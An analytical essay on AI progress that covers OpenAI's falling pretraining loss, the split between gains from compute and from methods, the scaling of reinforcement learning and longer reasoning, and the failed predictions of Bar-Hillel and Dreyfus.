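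The rise from 40% to 45% in more than three years understates the improvement on hard tokens, because it is a rise in a geometric mean over all tokens, and much of any program is easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or a variable name that has just appeared. If a model is certain of three-quarters of the tokens, a loss of 0.91 means that it gives the other tokens an average probability of 2.6%, and a loss of 0.80 means 4.1%. The newer model's average probability on the hard tokens is therefore more than 50% higher.

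The improvement was also very uneven. As Mowshowitz points out, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model with about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. This is good evidence that pretraining had not reached a floor and could still benefit from more compute. It comes from a single model, but that model would not have had a lower loss if pretraining had reached a floor. The plateau mostly reflects OpenAI's choice to build a series of cheaper base models and improve them with other training.

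At METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the published losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Average probability rose by a relative 2% a year, then 17%. The ratio between the two rates depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten. The slower line also averages over uneven progress, since the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by as much as about three and a half years at 0.022 a year.

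The horizontal axis is time, so neither slope measures the returns to compute. The 2020 scaling law offers a rough comparison. It predicts that loss falls by 8% a year if compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for leading models, so a loss of 0.91 would fall by 0.07 in the first year. OpenAI's base models improved at less than a third of the predicted rate until early 2026, then at more than twice the predicted rate. Under the same law, compute would have to grow 1.6-fold a year to produce the slow rate and 43-fold a year to produce the fast one. Nobody increases computing budgets 43-fold in a year, so if the law applies here, better methods or data must have contributed to the recent fall. The law may not apply, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted it to web pages, which are less predictable than code.

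The comparison is even rougher because the floor for OpenAI's code is unknown. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that this is one of four difficulties Pachocki raises. Going from 0.91 to 0.80 removes 12% of the total loss, but it would remove 35% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.6, and more than half if the floor were 0.7.

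### Why the loss began to fall faster

One explanation is that several delayed improvements arrived together. OpenAI put most of its effort into reasoning in 2024 and 2025, while researchers there and elsewhere kept finding better ways to pretrain. The first large base models after such a pause would combine years of accumulated methods with better data and bigger computing clusters. Larsen and colleagues describe the same mechanism in discussing a possible cap on pretraining loss. Unused algorithmic progress would accumulate under the cap, and a company that broke it could catch up very quickly. If this explains the steep fall in 2026, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

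Another explanation is that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed it up. That effect should continue and probably grow. Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which sounds more like a forecast than a description of past progress.

Anthropic's figures are weak evidence for the backlog explanation over AI-assisted research. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The backlog explanation predicts this difference, because a company that never paused has less to catch up on. If AI-assisted research were the main cause, Anthropic's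 curve should bend about as sharply as OpenAI's, since its researchers have had equally capable coding agents. The two companies used different test texts, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

An earlier episode makes catching up more plausible. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) examines Epoch AI's capabilities index by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attributed the second speed-up to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suggests it may be the same one-off gain from reasoning, reaching Anthropic a year later. The argument concerns capability scores and can't explain a change in pretraining loss, but it shows how a single improvement that companies adopt at different times can look like a general acceleration.

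The bend might also be an artefact of measurement. Ord raised this possibility, and critics have suggested several ways it could have happened:

- **More code in training.** Recent models train on more code, so they may have improved at predicting code in particular. Raschka expects some future gains to come from exactly this kind of work, such as deciding how much code to include.
- **A new tokenizer.** OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected the losses for this.
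- **A small sample.** OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of text.

The most serious worry is that OpenAI's figures cover only one company's code. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paloma* that any held-out text is a mixture of domains, and their benchmark measures hundreds of them separately. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested whether the choice of text matters by measuring 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that predicted one kind of text well usually predicted the others well too. This makes a large code-only effect less likely, but Ivanov couldn't test OpenAI's models, and the pattern was weaker for some individual datasets than for the three mixtures.

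The tokenizer could have affected the flat stretch, but it is a poor explanation for the bend. A newer tokenizer usually produces fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. If the change cut the number of tokens by 5%, a loss of 0.91 would rise to 0.96 with no change in how well the model predicts the text. That would hide some real progress between GPT-4 and the models that followed it, but it wouldn't make the loss fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. The small sample also matters less when comparing models, because they all predict the same text and an unusually hard passage raises all their losses.

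The fall in loss is probably real, and a backlog seems the most likely main cause. The evidence that AI-assisted research contributed little is weak, because it rests on the shape of one other company's curve. OpenAI could settle much of this by training models with its 2023 and 2026 recipes, using the same small amount of compute for each, and publishing the losses.

### A falling loss with no jump in capability

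Neither Epoch AI's capabilities index nor a similar one from METR has so far shown a break in early 2026, though a sudden improvement in prediction should appear in other measures too. According to Techkoll, a 5 December research note by METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggests a reason. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning, and OpenAI's models have improved at this and at prediction in different proportions over the years. Neither index limits how much a model can write, so improvements of either kind raise the score.

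This would also explain the opposite mismatch in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's loss was flat but capability accelerated. Epoch AI found that acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. Because several changes came within a few months of each other, Epoch AI couldn't separate the effect of training models to reason from that of writing longer answers.

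Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open-weight models came from better prediction, measured by pretraining loss, and how much came from other sources. At a fixed level of pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. So about half of the progress (with an error range of 35% to 75%) would have happened even if pretraining loss had plateaued.

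### How much of the progress did computing cause?

Researchers usually express gains from better methods and data in effective compute, that is, in how much compute they save.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured such gains directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a fully open model. They then trained models on combinations of recipes and text collections, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice, rather than by loss, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data.

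At the largest compute budget, six years of better data improved scores as much as 12.0 times the compute would have, and six years of better model recipes as much as 3.7 times. The two gains were almost independent, since adding the separate effects of data year and recipe year accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. The better recipes therefore also worked with older data.

The 2019 data consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 the collections drew on the whole web, and their makers filtered them with programs trained to recognise text that improves a model's performance. If the filters favoured text that looks like exam material, this may slightly exaggerate the gain from data.

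Multiplied together, the two gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimate of threefold a year, which Ord used, would come to about 730-fold over the same period. Scale explains part of the gap. Patel and Han's largest training run used a fifty-millionth of the compute xAI used for Grok 4, and some improvements help only in large models.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that much of the efficiency gained from better methods depends on scale. An earlier estimate had put the efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. They removed the main innovations of those years one at a time from small models and could account for less than a factor of ten. Other published improvements added less than another factor of ten. They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that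 the two have different scaling exponents, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Extrapolating that effect to the largest models of 2023, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the move to transformers. Methods for training small models had improved far more slowly than the usual estimates suggest.

When the value of a method depends on compute, we can't divide the credit for progress cleanly between them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 1×10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, using better methods. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10×10²⁵ FLOP, so the whole advance is worth ten times the compute. Dividing out the threefold increase in compute seems to leave a factor of 3.3 for the methods,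 but on the 2025 budget the new methods are worth only a factor of 2.5. The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 is a gain that needed both the new methods and the extra compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute gets 48% of the credit if that joint gain goes to the methods and 60% if it goes to compute.

For pretraining as a whole, the figures for recent years give a similar range. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, compute accounts for about 59% of the growth in effective compute. With Patel and Han's figure of 1.9-fold for efficiency, its share is 72%. Both percentages leave out reinforcement learning and the joint effects, so "somewhat more than half" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

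Even that may understate the contribution of methods. Patel and Han think model research was valuable mainly because it made large amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much research goes into preventing this. A method that only keeps huge runs from failing shows no gain in small-scale tests. Patel and Han compare the early models to sailboats and current ones to container ships, which aren't necessarily faster but can carry far more cargo. Similarly, in speech recognition, deep networks made it worthwhile to collect much more data.

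The comparison also suggests that data quality may matter less for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so its developers must choose its text carefully. A large model can still benefit from mediocre text, and strict filtering would leave so little text that its developers would have to train on it dozens of times.

### The case that limits remain

In November 2026 a panel of 12 experts published the latest report of AI100, a Stanford project that reviews the state of AI every five years. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report. The panel credits scaling with the main advances since 2021, but thinks the approach is running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for leading models costs too much. It expects further progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models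 to reason.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable human-written public text, and that developers would run out of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. A developer that starts with 18 trillion tokens, increases compute fivefold a year and divides the increase evenly between model size and text would reach 300 trillion in about three and a half years. Repeating the text up to four times would add nearly two more. After that, developers would have to rely on text written by models. Patel and Han, whose results make data the larger source of gains, did not test whether such text can replace human writing. They warn that if it can't, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

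The AI100 panel warned that its report would be "out of date by the time you read it", and OpenAI published its loss curve 12 days after the report came out. The curve weakens the impression that pretraining has already stopped producing gains, at least at OpenAI. It doesn't address the point about cost, because Pachocki did not say how much compute went into any of the models.

The writer Ramez Naam focuses on a different resource, research. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) disputes the theory that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that new ideas get harder to find. By his estimate, the loop in which better AI produces better AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

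Davidson explains that researchers usually measure that loop by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows faster than effort, each improvement more than offsets the extra effort needed for the next one, and progress can speed up even with a fixed amount of hardware. Improvements that work only at large scale make the ratio look too high, because companies were also buying more compute during the period measured. Davidson thinks this bias is small if companies measure every few months. In the invented example above, the bias is the difference between a factor of 3.3 and a factor of 2.5.

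New methods have ended most past plateaus, so Naam's argument bears on how long future ones will last. If each new method takes more research than the last, plateaus will get longer unless the number of researchers, human or artificial, keeps growing. Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but he wrote two months before OpenAI released its losses. A backlog of delayed research would be compatible with his view. If the loss is still falling by 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, with no comparable jump in spending, his estimate of the loop will look too low.

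## Computing spent on reinforcement learning and on longer reasoning

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet its models became far better at mathematics and programming over those years. Much of the gain came from two newer uses of compute. Reinforcement learning trains the model by trial and reward after pretraining. Longer reasoning uses extra compute every time the model answers.

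### How the two methods work

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical setup for maths problems. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes 16 separate solutions to each of 48 problems, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of final solution.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward, for example 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
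3. For each solution, the program subtracts the average reward of all 16 attempts at that problem.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average solutions become more likely and those in below-average solutions less likely.

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve sometimes, but not every time.

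Reinforcement learning is also a slow way to learn. In pretraining, the model is given the correct answer for every token it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write 14,000 tokens before receiving a single judgment. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

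Longer reasoning works because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. The model can write down an intermediate result, use it, detect a mistake and try another approach. A 30,000-token answer needs at least 30 times the compute of a 1,000-token answer.

The two methods depend on each other, because reinforcement learning trains the model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. Ord compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably built from it. At the same answer length, Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from being able to use about 30 times as many tokens productively.

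### The o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the o1 model and included the first public charts of how accuracy changes with compute spent on training and with compute spent on answering. The two charts show o1's accuracy on the AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians. In both, accuracy rises in a roughly straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

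OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of its charts, but Ord found a later version with labels. Each chart covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, longer reasoning raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while more training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times the training compute.

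If an answer cost one cent at 20% accuracy, it would cost 10 cents at 50% and a dollar at 80%. The first 30 points would add 9 cents and the next 30 would add 90. If the reinforcement learning behind the 20% model cost $100,000, reaching 50% through training alone would cost $10 million and reaching 80% would cost $1 billion. The lines can't stay straight forever, since accuracy stops at 100%, and Ord takes them to be the middle of an S-shaped curve.

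Measured in odds, a rise from 20% to 80% is a 16-fold improvement for 100 times the compute. That is a power law with an exponent of about 0.6, which happens to match the historical figure for chess programs. The exponent for training is half as large, about 0.3.

The "training compute" in the first chart is probably only the compute used for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that a chart of total compute would make little sense, because OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with unfinished pretraining. A hundredfold increase on that axis could therefore have added little to the total training compute.

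The extra computing used to answer questions is easier for outsiders to observe. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports that o1 took 70 hours on 400 puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes. o1 averaged over ten minutes per puzzle, compared with less than five seconds for GPT-4o.

A model can also use extra compute to make more attempts at a problem instead of longer ones. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, while OpenAI gives figures of both 9% and 12% for GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's result to 83%, and using a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Generating 1,000 attempts takes about a thousand times the compute of a single attempt, not counting the scoring.

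When a model makes many attempts at a problem, the difficulty is choosing between them. In a programming olympiad that allowed 50 submissions per problem, a version of o1 with extra training scored 213 points when a program selected what to submit. Random submissions would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed and no selection, the model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal, so it could write many more correct programs than it could pick out.

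### What limits reinforcement learning

The o1 charts cover one model and one exam. Khatri and colleagues wanted curves that could predict the result of a long run from its beginning, as scaling laws do for pretraining. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to its success rate on 1,000 maths problems held out of training:

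R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling, the success rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. This is the S-shaped curve from earlier, except that it starts above zero and can level off below 100%.

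The best recipe, which they call ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 61%, and B was about 2 in some of their experiments. With an invented starting point of 30%, the formula gives:

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ¼ | 31.8% |
| 1 | 45.5% |
| 4 | 59.2% |
| 16 | 60.9% |

Each row has four times the compute of the one before. The first two increases add nearly 14 points each, and the third adds less than two. A developer who stopped at the third row's compute might conclude that more reinforcement learning would still bring large gains.

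The formula predicted long runs well. The largest used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to its first half closely matched the second half. Three repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other.

The ceiling depends on the recipe as well as on the problems. In one comparison, changing the numerical precision of the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. One set of processors was generating solutions while another did the training, and rounding made the two disagree slightly about the probability of each token. The training formula divides one probability by the other, so small disagreements did real damage. Several other changes also raised the ceiling:

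- a different formula for turning rewards into adjustments
- more problems in each round of training
- up to 32,000 tokens per solution instead of 14,000, although this slowed progress at first
- a larger model, which overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute

Other choices, such as how to average the adjustments across solutions, mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. However, when the researchers removed components from the finished recipe one at a time, the ceiling hardly moved, even for some choices that had mattered a lot earlier. Some components seem to protect against the same problems.

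A training recipe that scores better in a short run can level off at a lower score in a long one, so comparing only the final scores of small experiments can be misleading. Banko and Brill saw the same pattern when they tested grammar-checking methods on a million words and then on a billion.

These ceilings apply to a fixed model training repeatedly on a fixed set of problems, so they don't show how far reinforcement learning could go with a steady supply of new problems. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a training system for its MAI-Thinking-1 model built for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps", a straight line like the one OpenAI showed. Such a line is consistent with an S-shaped curve, whose middle is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, justify both shapes theoretically and find that the accuracy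 of their forecasts varies with the training problems and the test.

### Ord's estimate and the replies to it

Ord checked his estimate against later models. From early o1 to the finished o3, reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold and AIME accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%, close to the expected rate. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 let o3 match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and GPT-5 seems to have had a similar advantage over o3. In this pattern, increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold improves scores about as much as tripling the length of reasoning, and increasing it 10,000-fold improves them about as much as reasoning for 100 times as long.

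He compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Earlier research suggests that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, which by his rule requires a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

Companies still got good value from scaling up reinforcement learning because they started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, as xAI's launch chart suggested they were for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before further growth became expensive. After that, companies would depend on longer answers, which cost more every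 time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes two points. The first is the estimate, which relies on slopes read from a few points on a graph. Training methods have also improved since o1. On comparable tests, performance rose more than twice as steeply with Khatri's recipe as with GRPO, an earlier standard method, though Khatri used far less compute than OpenAI. Doubling the slope would halve the exponent, reducing Ord's 10,000 to 100. His figure is therefore better read as a description of OpenAI's early reasoning models than as a constant.

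The cost of reaching a given level of capability has been falling quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year, although small models trained to imitate larger ones may perform better on benchmarks than in actual use.

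This reply works for someone who can wait. A task that costs $50,000 today might cost $5,000 next year, but anyone who wants the newest capability still pays the initial price. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests comparing how fast inference costs double with how fast the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles. If costs grow faster, each hour of work is getting more expensive to automate at the frontier.

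### The same loss with very different abilities

GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored about 20 points higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Lorica's figures were 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Epoch AI's more recent table has 128.8 and 147.1, because the index changes as Epoch AI adds tests and models. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is about the same as the gap between those two models.

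Reasoning may account for only part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 without a long chain of reasoning. If o3 started from GPT-4.1, reasoning accounts for under 10 of the 18 points in the newer table, and the rest came from OpenAI's other improvements.

DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison because the company disclosed how it built them. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. A month later R1, a reasoning model built on the same pretrained base, scored 139.7. According to Khatri and colleagues, the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental version, used 3.75% as much compute as the pretraining. The 6.6-point gain was larger than the best non-reasoning models typically made in a year, though users also had to pay for longer answers.

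GPT-4.5 adds a useful contrast, since its loss was much lower than o3's and about the same as GPT-5.5's:

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | higher | 128.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | lower | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | higher | 147.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | lower | 158.7 |

GPT-4.5 would rank well ahead of o3 by loss, but it scores almost 10 points lower on the index. In each pair of models with similar loss, the later one scores about 20 points higher. When two models come from the same generation of training methods, the one with lower loss scores about 10 points higher. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but these results fit the idea that better prediction and better reasoning each raise scores separately.

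Kaplan stressed that pretraining loss does not depend on later training. Longer reasoning doesn't lower it either, according to Pachocki's post, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki still considers loss important. He links OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

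### Did progress speed up once or for good?

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years up to late 2025 as in the two years before, with the pace changing in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. A later analysis found that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning. Epoch AI's report on acceleration describes the change as a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast.

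The dates don't fit perfectly, since April 2024 is five months before o1. Part of the reason may be statistical, because fitting two connected lines to scores that jump in September tends to place the bend before the jump. But models without reasoning also began improving faster. The best score rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 7.6 points among non-reasoning models in the next eight months. The early scores are uncertain by several points, so this is only a hint that reasoning wasn't the sole cause.

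Some people expect the faster trend to end. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the acceleration came from reinforcement learning rapidly catching up with pretraining in scale. Once it has caught up, the two can grow only as fast as total compute does. The acceleration would then leave progress less than a year ahead of the old trend. This agrees with Ord's account of why the early gains took so little compute.

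Scores up to mid-2026 show no return to the old pace of 6 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. At the old pace, the best model in June 2026 would have scored about 155, and at 14 points a year about 162. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. This is evidence that the speed-up had not ended by the time of GPT-5, but it could still be temporary. OpenAI's pretraining also began to improve quickly in early 2026, which could have kept the index rising even if gains from reinforcement learning had started to slow.

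### Why checkable answers matter

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and a program can supply millions of rewards only if it can check whether each attempt is correct. It can compare a number with the answer to a maths problem or run code against tests, but it can't reliably judge whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found progress accelerating concentrate on programming and mathematics, so progress in general may have sped up less.

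The first reasoning model already showed this unevenness. OpenAI asked people to compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o. They strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some natural-language tasks. The gains also differed by subject on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% |
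| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |

The difference probably arises because physics questions more often need a long calculation, while biology questions more often depend on knowing a fact. Reasoning for longer doesn't help a model recall a fact it never learned. The question format can't explain the difference, because all three subjects used the same kind of multiple-choice question.

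Cheng and colleagues tested how far training on mathematics carries over to other tasks. They trained two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not make it better at everything else.

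To find out why, they sorted Qwen's solutions by strategy, such as searching every possibility or deriving the answer with algebra. Across a set of sampled answers, Qwen used an average of 3.24 strategies per question before the training and 2.66 afterwards. Reinforcement learning had mostly shifted it towards strategies that work on maths problems. This helps on another task if the same strategies work there, but hurts if they crowd out strategies that the task needs. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 earlier attempts at the same question, though it might have appeared in a larger sample.

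The same shift can make a model more reliable while narrowing what it can do. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time before training, then solve one 80% of the time and never solve the other. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 5% to 40%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem, it now solves only one, when before it would almost certainly have solved both. Cheng and colleagues often saw this pattern in mathematics. But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the untrained Qwen rarely solved, training on mathematics raised success both on one attempt, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and with 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%.

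There is much less evidence for translation and speech, and the gains from extra compute at answer time look smaller. Extra steps raised the score of Cohere's translation model by less than one point. Translation also lacks a dependable reward, because automatic scoring programs are poor at distinguishing between good translations. A model trained to score well on one of these programs could learn the program's mistakes.

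Speech recognition has a better reward because a program can count the wrong words in a transcript. Longer reasoning should help a recogniser choose between words that sound alike, as larger models already do from context. It is less likely to help with a word covered by noise, because reasoning can't recover sound that was never in the recording.

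## Arguments that understanding needs something more computing cannot supply

A machine can't recover a word that noise has wiped from a recording, however long it reasons. Since 1960, critics have argued that understanding language in general also requires something that faster computers don't supply. They disagreed about what that is, but each predicted that machines would fail at some task, so their arguments can be checked against later results.

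### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, tells a very short story. Little John was looking for his toy box and finally found it. "The box was in the pen." John was very happy. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, and a translator into most languages has to choose between two different words. Bar-Hillel argued as follows:

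1. To translate the sentence, a machine must work out which kind of pen the writer means.
2. The surrounding words don't settle this. Readers know that toy boxes fit inside playpens and not inside writing pens.
3. The machine would therefore need an encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and no encyclopedia could hold everything people know.
4. So no "existing or imaginable" program can choose the right meaning, except by a trick that fails on the next example.

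He supported the third step with the example of a room that contains eight chairs. Anyone who knows there are eight also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

He also argued that using nearby words to choose a meaning would not solve the problem. A program that learned that "pen" near "inkstand" means the writing tool would translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrongly.

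Bar-Hillel also argued that returns to effort would diminish. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible combinations of English renderings. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 81 combinations remain. The program has eliminated more than 99% of the possibilities, but a random choice among the rest has only a 1 in 81 chance of being right. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent to remain permanently out of reach. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and predicted that, despite all the progress in hardware, unaided machine translation would "never approach that of qualified human translators".

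That prediction has failed for general text in widely used languages, as the recent WMT competitions show. Language models can also solve most Winograd schemas, which pose the same kind of problem as his sentence about the pen, so such sentences aren't the obstacle he thought they were. His warning about the last few percent has held up better, because translation in specialised fields such as law is still far from solved.

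His mistake was in the third step, where he assumed that somebody would have to put the knowledge into the machine fact by fact. Language models pick it up by predicting text. Few people write that boxes are bigger than pens, but many write about what they keep in boxes and what they do with pens, and a model that predicts those sentences well has learned something about the sizes involved. Bar-Hillel had considered a related idea from Warren Weaver, who thought that a machine could settle any word's meaning by looking at enough of the neighbouring words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already knows a great deal. Modern systems support his point, because they use context well only after training on trillions of words. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the survey in which his argument appeared, also criticises the "overestimation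 of statistics", though the statistical approach eventually worked.

### Dreyfus's tree

In a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up Bar-Hillel's complaint and extended it to the whole field. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, found the same pattern in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition: an early success, then a stall. He asked whether researchers were in the position of someone approaching the speed of light, for whom each further gain is harder, or of someone climbing a tree to reach the moon. He thought it was the tree, for these reasons:

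1. People notice what matters without checking everything, tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerate ambiguity.
2. A digital computer works through explicit, separate steps.
3. Those three human abilities can't be broken down into such steps.
4. Early programs succeeded at tasks that don't need the abilities, so their success is no progress towards the tasks that do.

Dreyfus then sorted tasks by how well computers could ever do them. He classed translating a natural language as "totally intractable" for digital computers, and thought they could handle chess and difficult proofs only to a small extent. Doing better, he argued, would require an entirely different, non-digital kind of machine.

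The forecasts about particular tasks went badly. Dreyfus had emphasized that a chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out that a program called MacHack beat Dreyfus himself a few years later. Dreyfus had also mocked Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, for predicting in 1957 that a computer would prove an important theorem within ten years. Simon was much too early, but in 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, running on digital computers, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

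These results count against the third step. A neural network does nothing but arithmetic in explicit steps, yet nobody has to write down the rule by which it resolves an ambiguity. But Dreyfus was right about the programs he was criticising. Researchers in translation and speech had to abandon hand-written rules, and more computing did not make those rules adequate. The researchers changed their methods but kept using digital computers, a possibility his report doesn't allow for.

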